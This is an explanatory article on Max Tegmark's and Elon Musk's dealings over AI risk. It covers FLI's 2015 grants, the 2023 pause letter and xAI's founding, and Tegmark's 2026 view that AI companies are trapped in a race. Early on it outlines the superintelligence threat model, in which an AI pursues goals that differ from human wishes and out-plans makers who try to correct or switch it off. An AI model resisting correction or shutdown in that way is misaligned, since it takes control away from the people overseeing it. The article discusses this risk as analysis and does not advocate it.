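# Max Tegmark and Elon Musk on AI risk, from the 2015 donation to the failing grade for xAI

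## How Musk came to fund and advise Tegmark's institute, 2014 to 2019

Max Tegmark is a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who wrote the popular science book *Our Mathematical Universe*. Elon Musk runs the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and in 2023 he started an AI company, xAI. The two have dealt with each other publicly mostly through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. Tegmark co-founded it in Boston in March 2014, according to *When Machines Run Amok*, Rose's Wall Street Journal review of one of Tegmark's later books. His co-founders included the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark and Victoria Krakovna, who later became a safety researcher at the AI laboratory DeepMind. Musk advised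 the institute, paid for most of its first research grants, and took part in its 2015 and 2017 conferences.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The argument that AI poses such a risk starts with the possibility of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. A further possibility is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at such work. A superintelligent system would pursue whatever goals its makers had built or trained into it. If those goals differed from what people wanted, its makers might be unable to correct it or switch it off, because it would out-plan them. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and added that AI was potentially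 more dangerous than nuclear weapons. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (The New York Times, 2018) reproduces the post.

Rose wrote that many computer scientists fiercely resisted the idea of a superintelligence running amok, but thought the idea had gained ground in a few years, partly because of Tegmark. Rose named Tegmark, Musk, Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking as leading proponents of "AI safety" research. That circle was small in 2014, and Musk already advised another organisation in it, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. By January 2015 the centre was calling him "CSER advisor" (CSER, 2015). Tallinn belonged to both CSER and FLI, so Musk had more than one connection to FLI.

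Musk's title of adviser seems to have carried little formal power. FLI's five current directors are responsible for its positions. Even in the 2015 grant-making, where Musk had the most obvious reason to want a say, an outside review panel chose the projects. His visible contributions were money, his presence at conferences, and a name that brought press attention to a subject most people had never heard of.

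### The Puerto Rico conference and the pledge

In early January 2015 FLI gathered AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan for a long weekend of talks called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". The programme, in Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), shows that the institute was very close to the industry from the start. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before, sat on the organising committee with Tegmark. So did Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who with Norvig wrote the standard AI textbook. Tallinn, FLI and CSER provided the money and organisational support. FLI admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission.

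Musk spoke on the Sunday afternoon, in a session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which an AI good enough at AI research improves its own design, each new version is better at making further improvements, and ability climbs far past the human level in a short time. Bostrom, Tallinn and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman spoke in the same session. FLI posted slides for those three but none for Musk. In a December 2026 interview, translated into Chinese in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk recalled that someone at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico years earlier had proposed giving AI the goal of maximising the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. That conference was almost certainly the 2015 meeting.

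The conference produced a list of research priorities, and an open letter followed. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) described the signatories as leaders in AI together with experts in law, economics and risk. The letter called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", but did not ask any laboratory to slow down. Until then, AI research had concentrated on techniques that would work equally well for any purpose. FLI wanted researchers to also take responsibility for whether a system did what people wanted.

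Musk pledged the money on 15 January, ten days after the conference closed. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quoted him as saying that leading researchers thought AI safety mattered and "I agree with them, so I'm today committing $10M". Tegmark, then FLI's president, presented the programme as friendly to technology, which he said was "what's made 2015 better than the stone age". FLI would run the grants, and anyone in the world could apply. CSER reported that most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to related work in economics, law, ethics and policy.

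### Where the $10 million went

The fullest account of the spending is GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), in which a second donor, the Open Philanthropy Project, explained its own contribution. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that then shared staff with the charity evaluator GiveWell, had followed the competition from the inside. FLI's call for proposals was the first wave of the $10 million programme and offered about $6 million in grants. Musk's contribution to this round was capped at $6 million from the outset, and FLI had to pay it out evenly, at $2 million a year for three years.

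Under this condition, FLI could spend the full $6 million only if it funded nothing but three-year projects. Applicants could ask for one, two or three years of support, and they generally asked for the same amount each year. If the panel gave $500,000 of the first year's $2 million to one-year projects, it would have $1.5 million left for three-year projects, which would use another $1.5 million in each of the next two years. FLI would then spend $5 million in total, leaving $1 million unspent.

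Nearly 300 teams applied. Open Philanthropy's programme officer Howie Lempel read the first-round applications with help from a technical adviser, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded, and around May they told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. Open Philanthropy sat in on the review panel in late June and then settled on $1,186,000, enough to cover every proposal the panel had placed among the strongest. It also persuaded many applicants to stretch short projects over more years so that they could draw on Musk's money.

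On 1 July 2015, FLI announced grants of about $7 million to 37 projects, an average of just under $200,000 each. Musk supplied roughly five-sixths of the money. Business Insider's *We now know how Elon Musk's $10 million donation will help ensure* and GiveWell both count Open Philanthropy's money in the total, so Fortune (2015) overstated Musk's share when it described the whole $7 million as part of his donation.

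The winners were a varied lot:

- Russell at Berkeley, Owain Evans at Oxford and Paul Christiano each led work on value learning, in which an AI system infers what people want from watching what they do, so that nobody has to write the goal down in full.
- Benja Fallenstein, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, worked on how to keep a superintelligent system's interests aligned with human values. This was the project closest to the fears that Musk had voiced in public.
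- Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon set out to make AI systems explain their decisions to people.
- Heather Roff studied how to keep AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control", and Michael Webb of Stanford how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial.
- Oxford and Cambridge received money for a joint research centre on AI policy.

Open Philanthropy was pleased overall and thought the panel had chosen well, favouring neither mainstream academics nor people already working on AI safety, but it had several complaints about the process. FLI was then run entirely by volunteers and worked to a compressed schedule. Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong proposals than it had expected from the number of high-quality ones FLI reported after the first round. FLI also told finalists that bids under $100,000 stood a better chance, which pushed budgets down, and some strong proposals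 from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this partly explained why deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was under-represented among the winners. The gap is notable in hindsight because OpenAI and later xAI built their models on deep learning.

This round accounts for $6 million of the $10 million. The other $4 million is much harder to trace. On its current finance page, *Finances*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) says that Musk gave "seed funding" for the first academic grant programme in AI safety, but it gives no amount. Musk also appears among the sponsors of FLI's 2017 conference, again without an amount. The solid figure for what Musk's gift funded is therefore $6 million in research grants, and the $10 million is better described as a pledge than as money that was all spent.

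Even $6 million mattered a great deal in 2015. Open Philanthropy called the competition the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety, and said that Musk was the only funder besides itself. Tegmark told Bloomberg, in a remark that Business Insider repeated, that he backed the programme because he saw a race between the growing power of technology and people's wisdom in handling it. On that view, research grants are an obvious way to help people become wise enough in time.

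### Asilomar, and Musk's absence in 2019

FLI held its second conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. It opened with a two-day workshop where grant-holders including Russell, Evans, Veloso and Christiano presented the work that the grants had funded. The main meeting ran from 5 to 8 January. The programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists the sponsors as Musk, Tallinn, the Open Philanthropy Project, the investor Alexander Tamas and a research centre at MIT.

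Musk took part in a nine-person panel on the Saturday, in a session called "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?". The others were Hassabis, Russell, Bostrom, Tallinn, Selman, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers and the writer Sam Harris. Tegmark, who had helped organise the conference and had given the welcoming remarks, moderated. The question for the panel was what is likely to happen if people succeed in building human-level AGI, and what we would like to happen. The Puerto Rico meeting had been closed to the public, but this time FLI put the recording on YouTube and promoted it in its *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

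The conference is remembered mainly for the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 short guidelines for AI research that FLI then opened for signature. The Wikipedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* lists 1,797 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 from other people, and names Musk and Hawking among the signatories. Under one of the principles, "Race Avoidance", teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. By signing, Musk publicly opposed what people in the field call race dynamics, where each company speeds up because it expects its rivals to. He started xAI six years later. Signing was easy because the principles were voluntary and carried no penalty, but they still provide a standard he accepted, against which his later actions can be judged.

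Musk and several of the people who would soon be competing hardest to build AGI attended the Asilomar conference, so the principle looks more pointed now than it may have at the time. Conn lists Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, and Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI among those present. Amodei, by then also at OpenAI, spoke on a panel about technical research.

Musk seems to have missed FLI's next conference. FLI returned to Puerto Rico in January 2019 to discuss AGI specifically, and Tegmark opened the main conference with a talk on the challenge it posed. The programme in *Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019) includes a panel on whether to build superintelligence at all and a talk on racing and cooperation, but it does not mention Musk. He is also missing from the biographies in *Beneficial AGI Participants* (Future of Life Institute, 2019). A guest could have come without a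 biography, but it is much more likely that Musk stayed away, because FLI had billed him prominently at the two earlier meetings.

It is less clear when Musk stopped being listed as an adviser. As late as 2022, the Wikipedia article *Future of Life Institute* named him on the institute's board of advisers, and people still repeat the description. But by September 2026, Future of Life Institute's *Our people* had no list of advisers and did not mention Musk. It listed Tegmark as founder and chair, Aguirre as president and chief executive, and Tallinn, Chita-Tegmark and Krakovna as the other directors. A separate biography page, Future of Life Institute's *Elon Musk*, was still online in March 2026 but appears to be a leftover. It described him as the founder of SpaceX and Tesla Motors and mentioned no role at FLI. "Former adviser" is the safest description, though FLI may have stopped publishing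 a list of advisers without anyone formally leaving.

He has also become a less important donor. FLI says it has received more than 1,800 donations since the first grant programme, and that its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, the programmer behind the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who made a major gift in 2021. FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, more than four times Musk's entire pledge. It now refuses money from any company trying to build AGI, naming Anthropic and "Elon Musk's SpaceXAI" as examples. It also says that no donor influences its positions except Tallinn, who votes as a director. Donor influence became a contentious issue with the pause letter of 2023.

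### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk responded to his fear of AI in two very different ways in 2015. He funded academic safety research through the grants, and he helped found OpenAI as an independent laboratory. The New York Times described OpenAI's aim as creating superintelligence with safeguards to keep it under control. Musk has said he helped found it because of a falling-out with Larry Page.

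Tegmark described Page's side of the argument in *Life 3.0*, his 2017 book about the future of AI. A Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* draws on the book to describe a conversation in which Page argued passionately that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. On this view, holding digital minds back would be wrong, and people should let the best minds win. The view has some force, because if what makes a life matter is the mind and not the material it runs on, preferring humans because they are humans looks like a prejudice. The usual reply is that nobody knows whether the minds that win would care about anything worth caring about, or have any experience at all, and if they did not, the loss would be permanent. Musk endorsed the book as a compelling guide to the choices ahead, according to Penguin Random House's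 *Life 3.0* page.

Musk gave his own version in the December 2026 interview with the Jewish magazine Tablet. In Huxiu's translation, he used to stay at Page's house once or twice a month, and they talked about the future of AI dozens of times, perhaps hundreds. They fell out at Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley, in front of many friends. Musk said they had to make sure that humans would still exist and that machine consciousness would not be all that was left. Page called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favours his own species, and Musk asked him which team he was on. Musk calls this the last straw. By his account, Google then had most of the world's top AI talent, computing power and money, and Page, who was in charge, did not seem to care whether humanity survived. So Musk decided to start OpenAI as Google's opposite, a nonprofit that would publish its work as open source.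 *חשבתי שאני יהודי*, in the Israeli newspaper Maariv, reports the same sequence from the interview, with the insult leading to OpenAI.

Page's outlook is the better-supported half of this story, because Tegmark had published an account of it nine years before the interview, when Musk had no AI company of his own to promote. But Tegmark was hardly neutral, since he had taken Musk's money and shared his worries, and neither account is Page's own. The dates also conflict. The Journal's essay puts the conversation in 2017, which cannot be right if it was the quarrel that led to OpenAI, founded in 2015. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson puts the fight in 2013, which would leave about two years between the last straw and OpenAI's founding. Perhaps several arguments have merged in the retelling, which would be natural if there really were dozens. Page also attended the 2017 Asilomar conference on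 making AI beneficial, which does not quite fit the picture of a man indifferent to the outcome.

Musk has consistently said this year that the motive for founding OpenAI was to offset Google. He repeated this in July 2026 to Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports that he also told her the plan may have achieved the opposite of what he intended, because founding OpenAI, and the later split that produced Anthropic, had sped up the race he had hoped to slow.

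## The 2023 pause letter and the founding of xAI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and rival companies rushed out similar products. Musk had resigned from OpenAI's board in early 2018 and disliked what the organization had become. In a tweet of 17 February 2023, quoted in Fortune (2023), he complained that the nonprofit he had helped to found was now a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". Over the next six weeks he registered an AI company of his own and signed a letter from Tegmark's institute asking AI companies to pause their most advanced work, two actions that are hard to reconcile.

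### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the companies could not arrange one quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared, independently audited safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, official tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic material and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

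The request covered training, the long computation in which a model learns from data, but not systems already on the market. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI firm Hugging Face, objected that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so the pause could apply to runs above some threshold. It gave no figure, and neither document explained how outsiders would check that a company had stopped. The halt might also have changed very little at OpenAI, the leading company. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that September, in a discussion transcribed as Rev's *AI Safety Panel*, that OpenAI was not going to train GPT-5 in those six months anyway.

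Someone shared FLI's letter on social media before the embargo ended, and pranksters added false names. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reports that more than 1,100 people, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, had signed by the night of Tuesday 28 March. The letter now has 31,810 signatures.

Musk's name dominated the coverage. Fortune (2023) opened its report of 29 March with him and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Two days later Reuters used "Musk-backed campaign" in a headline, and the AFP story that ran in The Star as *Elon Musk’s AI letter is a ‘hot mess’ of hype, say critics* (2023) attributed the whole letter to him. He had not written it. FLI said its own staff wrote it in consultation with Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, and that the other signatories learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign. FLI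 had an obvious interest in this version, but the claim was specific, and Bengio or Russell could easily have contradicted it.

At a technology conference in France on 16 June, Musk said he "didn’t think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but had wanted to put his own view on record (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*).

### How the company came together

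When the letter became public, Musk's company was nineteen days old and almost nobody outside it knew that it existed. The main dates are these:

- 28 February 2023: Prakash (2023), in *Elon Musk is working on a rival to the ‘woke’ A.I. company*, relayed a report that Musk had begun work on a competitor to OpenAI.
- 9 March: Musk registered X.AI in Nevada. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* describes the filing, which lists Musk as sole director and Jared Birchall as secretary and authorises the sale of 100 million shares.
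- 22 March: the date on the letter, which was public by 28 March.
- 14 April: the Nevada filing surfaced in the press. ABS-CBN's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* (2023) carried the AFP story.
- 18 April: Fortune (2023) covered an interview in which Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson about his plan for a ChatGPT rival called TruthGPT.
- 12 July: Musk launched xAI publicly. Two days later he said it was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, a remark reported by McBride and Metz (2023), in *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*.

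Anyone who followed technology news in late March, including FLI's staff, could therefore have known that Musk was planning a rival to OpenAI, though the press had not reported that he had already incorporated it.

### Whether he signed to slow his rivals

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a former OpenAI board member, made a mild version of the charge on the day of the launch, telling Fortune (2023) that he was a little wary of anyone who called for a pause while trying to speed up his own work. Hoffman was a competitor, having co-founded the AI start-up Inflection, but the dates support his point.

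Others went further and accused Musk of signing to hold his rivals back while he caught up. The terms of the letter give this some support. xAI was less than three weeks old and had nothing close to GPT-4. The pause would have stopped OpenAI from training anything more powerful than GPT-4, but Musk could still have hired researchers, bought chips and trained models up to that level. He did recruit from Google's DeepMind and from Microsoft. Two other signatories, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, also ran AI companies.

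Musk's record of warnings counts against the charge. At an MIT symposium in 2014, the year before he co-founded OpenAI, he likened building advanced AI to summoning a demon (TechRadar). He had no lab racing to build AGI then, so he had no rivals in that race to slow down. His August 2017 tweet calling AI "vastly more risk than North Korea", which Fortune (2023) reproduced in a history of his remarks, is weaker evidence because by then he was backing OpenAI against Google. Even if he had believed in the danger for nine years, by 2023 he could also have stood to profit from warning about it.

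If Musk never expected a pause, as he claimed, he can hardly have been counting on six months to catch up. But he made that claim in June, when the pause had plainly failed, and someone who expects everyone to ignore a request gives up nothing by signing it. Six months would not have helped him much in any case. FLI argued in its FAQ that a pause of that length was too short for other countries to catch up with the leading companies, and the same reasoning applies to a firm starting from zero.

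Musk's lobbying that autumn is mixed evidence too. At a closed Senate forum on 13 September, he told senators not to worry about self-driving cars and to concentrate on "deeper AI", according to a person in the room who spoke to Fortune (2023). This advice suited his interests as head of Tesla. A few days later, on the panel with Brockman, he argued for a government agency to regulate AI and compared it to the referee that every sport needs. Such an agency would have had authority over xAI as well, so he would not be expected to ask for one if he only wanted to hobble OpenAI.

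The dates show that Musk was already building a competitor to OpenAI when he called for a pause. They cannot show why he called for it, because they would look the same whether he feared AI and also wanted to beat OpenAI, or only wanted to beat OpenAI. His 2014 warnings make rivalry alone a much less likely motive. He probably both feared AI and stood to benefit from a pause.

Musk argued that xAI would be the safer builder. In July he said that the safest AI would be one built to be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023), presumably because such a system would find people too interesting to destroy. His argument fits badly with the letter he had signed four months earlier, in which FLI wrote that decisions about such technology "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

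### What Tegmark said about him in 2023

Within days of the letter's release, before the Nevada filing surfaced, Tegmark told Reuters it was "quite hilarious" that people suspected Musk of trying to hold back his competitors (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). He added that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter and that it was not about one company. It is unclear whether Tegmark knew about X.AI at that point. His reply adequately addresses FLI's motives, but Musk could have had reasons for signing that FLI did not share.

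Musk was a major topic when Tegmark discussed the letter in a long interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that April. According to the timestamps on the podcast's page, the chapter headed "Elon Musk" ran for about 22 minutes, compared with 25 for the letter and 11 for regulation.

By September xAI had been publicly announced, and Tegmark had to explain why Musk, who had asked for a pause, was now building what he had wanted paused. He told MIT Technology Review, in an interview copied as AIPressRoom's *Six months on from the “pause” letter*, that Musk "feels he has to also stay in the game". Since 2024 he has developed this view of Musk as someone caught in a race. Tegmark thus accepted that Musk was speeding up, but blamed the competition around him. FLI had been equally charitable to Musk's rivals, so this was not a special favour to a donor. In its March FAQ, it wrote that the laboratories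 probably wanted a pause themselves but felt competitive pressure to carry on. However, every company in the race can use this excuse, and if they all do, none of them will slow down.

Tegmark was warmer still when he and Musk appeared together at Tesla, on the panel with Brockman and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. He told the audience that he had founded FLI "together with Elon", although Musk is not among the five people usually listed as its founders. He praised Musk for having the guts to describe audacious, positive futures. He also pressed Brockman on the pause. He said he would trust a promise to slow down a Tesla more if he knew the car had brakes, and asked what would make OpenAI stop and how it would resist commercial pressure to continue. Brockman replied that OpenAI often held back to investigate odd experimental results, but that he wanted "maximum velocity" towards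 a good future. Tegmark did not ask Musk the same question, although Musk had launched his own AI company two months earlier.

He also said on the panel that he had not expected the letter to cause an immediate pause. He repeated this to Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, and said his aim was to legitimise the subject, because researchers who were privately anxious feared being branded as "Luddite scaremongers". He had a good case that the letter had achieved this. He pointed to Senate hearings and to a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, and Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that FLI had failed to win a moratorium but might be winning a longer fight over public opinion. However, his account slightly simplifies what FLI said at the time. In its March FAQ, FLI called a real pause by the racing companies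 its "central hope", although it also expected the letter to build political will for slower reforms.

### Whose priorities the letter served

Because Musk had paid for FLI's first grants, some critics suspected that the institute was speaking for him. Reuters first described the Musk Foundation as FLI's primary donor, then corrected its story to call the foundation "a major" donor, without giving a percentage. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported Tegmark's denial along with Musk's $10 million pledge in 2015 and his continuing role as an external adviser.

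The financial version of this suspicion is weak. Buterin, FLI's largest donor, gave two years before the letter, so by 2023 FLI could probably have carried on without Musk's support. Musk's money also did not create FLI's outlook, since the institute was already about ten months old when he made his pledge. His advisory role is a fairer ground for concern, and FLI could have avoided some of the trouble by disclosing that role and his plans for a rival company next to his signature.

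Mitchell made a different criticism, which applies whatever Musk's share of the budget. She told Reuters that FLI had taken a lot of questionable ideas for granted and so promoted priorities and a view of AI that served the institute's own backers. She said that ignoring the harms AI was already doing was "a privilege that some of us don't have". The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), a paper on the harms of large language models that Mitchell had written with Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and a fourth author. Gebru also criticised the letter, and Bender called some of its claims "unhinged". BusinessWorld ran a later version of the Reuters story, which quoted a joint statement placing accountability "not with the artefacts but with their builders".

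Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work FLI had also cited, thought it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed a warning about propaganda after a reported rise in misinformation on Twitter under his ownership. Another cited researcher, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, stood by the letter, and by July he was an adviser to xAI.

Tegmark replied that citing someone meant only that the person cited supported the sentence in question, and that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) added in its FAQ that the two concerns were compatible and that it had also worked on present harms, through the European Union's AI Act and American action against misleading AI claims. FLI's wider work supports this reply, and several of the letter's proposals, such as liability and watermarking, would have helped with existing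 harms. But the pause itself, the letter's best-known proposal, would have stopped only models that did not yet exist, while the systems Mitchell was worried about stayed on sale.

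## What Tegmark has said about Musk's part in the AI race since 2024

Tegmark first described Musk as a possible ally in Washington, and two years later as unable to leave the AI race he had joined. Tegmark's explanation of that race matters more than his remarks about Musk because it is also his argument for government regulation.

### A hoped-for ally in Washington

Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024 with Musk's public support. A week later, Tegmark discussed the coming administration's AI policy with the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson at the Web Summit, a large technology conference in Lisbon. Nextgov's *What Trump 2.0 means for tech and AI regulation* (2024) reports that Musk's growing influence was a leading topic of the session.

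In an interview with Davies (2024), *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*, Tegmark argued that Musk's influence on Trump could lead to more AI safety standards. He said Republicans were instinctively against all regulation, but Musk had "put his money where his mouth was" by breaking with Altman and Google to support a proposed AI law in California. The bill, SB 1047, would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it that September. Musk's support for it is some of the best evidence that he meant what he said about regulation, because it would probably have bound his own company, xAI.

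Tegmark said it would make "a big difference" whether Trump listened more to Musk or to the opponents of regulation, but he did not predict that Musk would prevail. It was also unclear what Musk would advise. Axios' *Musk is AI policy's giant question mark* (2024) described him as having two very different personas on AI regulation.

On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI safety. Before the repeal, Tegmark had called the order "quite weak regulation" and said its loss would make little difference. He should have been more disappointed that Musk seemed to lose interest. Transformer's *Does Elon still care about AI safety*, a commentary from early 2025, found that Musk did not appear to have posted about AI policy since the election, and called the situation in Washington close to a worst case for AI safety. Transformer thought it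 more likely that other projects had distracted him than that he lacked influence. He may have lobbied in private, but if so, it had little visible effect.

### The statement Musk did not sign

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a second appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence. As quoted in FLI's newsletter, it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". The 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause, while the new statement set no end date and its two conditions might never be met. But it left companies free to build AI short of superintelligence, including models far more powerful than GPT-4.

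More than 15,000 people had signed by the evening of 22 October. According to the AFP report in Space Daily, supporters included former US national security adviser Susan Rice, the Vatican's AI expert Paolo Benanti, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, and the singer will.i.am. Tegmark told AFP that companies should not pursue superintelligence without a regulatory framework. He was speaking about the industry in general, but the criticism applies to xAI as much as to OpenAI.

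Musk did not sign the Superintelligence Statement. A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, urged him to do so, along with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. All three had said publicly that they would go slower if they could or that they wished for more time, and the post argued that these remarks were close to what FLI was proposing.

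Musk signed the 2023 letter even though, by his own account, he did not expect a pause. A belief that the 2025 proposal to ban superintelligence was hopeless therefore does not explain why he didn't sign it. He may have objected to a ban with no end date, or to any ban on superintelligence, because he thinks it can be made safe. He also had much more to lose by 2025, because xAI had become an established competitor.

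*Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, another forum post from this period that appears to be by Tegmark, divides people who worry about AI into two camps. One wants its own company or country to reach superintelligence first and to do it safely, and the other wants nobody to race there. According to the post, most people, including top decision-makers, overlook this division and see only supporters and opponents of AI, and the statement was meant partly to make the division visible. Whatever he has signed, Musk belongs in the first camp because he runs xAI. The distinction helps explain how he and Tegmark could share a fear for a decade and still end up on different sides.

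Tegmark still hoped to persuade Musk. The Wall Street Journal (2026) profiled Tegmark on 4 January, describing him as a physicist who had appealed to both the pope and Musk over AI safety.

### "Dario is right"

By the summer of 2026, Tegmark was more hopeful about Washington, for reasons that had little to do with Musk. He told TIME that he had seen more change in US policymaking in three months than in the previous decade (*Max Tegmark*, 2026). TIME attributed this change to voters worried about jobs, data centres and children's use of AI, and to lawmakers responding with legislation.

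Then the companies' own leaders began to call for restraint. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* recounts. Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei. Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right", which Brewster (2026) uses as a headline.

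Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* described all three men as calling for a slowdown, stronger safeguards and government-backed oversight. That gives Musk too much credit, because his reply did not say that xAI would train smaller models, delay a release or let outsiders check anything. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns, so companies could not count on the White House to turn their agreement into a rule.

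### Trapped in the same race

Seven weeks later Tegmark gave an interview to Riccardo Luna of the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera. A summary by the news site Open, carried in Zazoom's *L'Ai è già fuori controllo L'allarme di Tegmark fisico del MIT* (2026), quotes him as saying that AI is "already out of control" and that Musk and Altman are "trapped" (*in trappola*). According to a headline on the same page, Tegmark knows both men. L'Italiano's *«L'Ai è già fuori controllo». L'allarme di Tegmark, fisico del MIT* (2026) reports him saying that the technology giants cannot "break the curse". A second summary, Zazoom's *Max Tegmark lancia l'allarme sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), describes Musk and Altman as "prisoners of the same race" and reports that Tegmark calls on governments and international institutions to step in.

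In Lisbon Tegmark had said that losing control of AGI would be "game over for humanity", and in October 2026 he said that the loss of control had already happened. He can hardly have meant the same thing both times. Open connects the later remark to companies that seem unable to leave a technological competition, so by "out of control" Tegmark probably meant, at least in part, that nobody controls how AI is being developed.

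Tegmark had already described such a trap in 2023, when he told the Guardian that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" (*AI-focused tech firms locked in 'race to the bottom', warns MIT professor*, 2023). But his view of Musk had changed. In 2024 Musk had publicly disagreed with Altman over regulation. In 2026 Tegmark put the two of them in the same position, and asked the rest of the world to do what he had once hoped Musk might help do from inside the White House.

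### Why each company races

Companies can end up racing even when all of them would prefer not to. In this example, two AI companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The scores show how good each outcome is for each company, and they are invented for illustration, not taken from Tegmark.

| | Company B slows | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
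| **Company A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Company A does not know what B will do. If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by slowing down together. This is called a prisoner's dilemma.

A promise to slow down does not solve the problem, because even if A believes B's promise, A's best choice is still to race, which gives it 4 instead of 3. Statements like those of September 2026 are therefore weak evidence of what a company will do, because a company that intended to race would also be glad to hear its rivals promise restraint and would lose nothing by agreeing with them.

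A government can change the scores by penalizing racing, say by 2 points. Racing against a rival that slows down then brings 2, less than the 3 from slowing, and racing against another racer brings minus 1, less than the 0 from slowing. Slowing is now better whatever the other company does, so both slow down and get 3. This is why someone in the race might sincerely ask for regulation, as Musk did when he backed the California bill. It is also why Tegmark told Davies that national safety standards were the only way to stop the race between American companies.

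The argument is harder to apply between countries, because no government has authority over both the United States and China to impose the penalty. Tegmark answers that the two are in a "suicide race". He argues that if whoever builds AGI first loses control of it, winning is worth nothing, so each country has a selfish reason to restrain its own companies even without a treaty. He expects that both would then press their allies to do the same. This works only if governments believe the danger is great, and Trump's comments in September suggest that he did not.

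### Musk's reasons for building AI

A company is less tempted to race the more dangerous it thinks AI is. Suppose, in the example, that racing may end in a disaster that leaves everyone with 0 points. If a lone racer puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent, it can expect 3.6 points, which still beats the 3 from slowing down. Above 25 per cent, its expected score falls below 3, and it would rather slow down if it were sure its rival would too. It would then need a reliable way to check on the others, but no penalty for racing.

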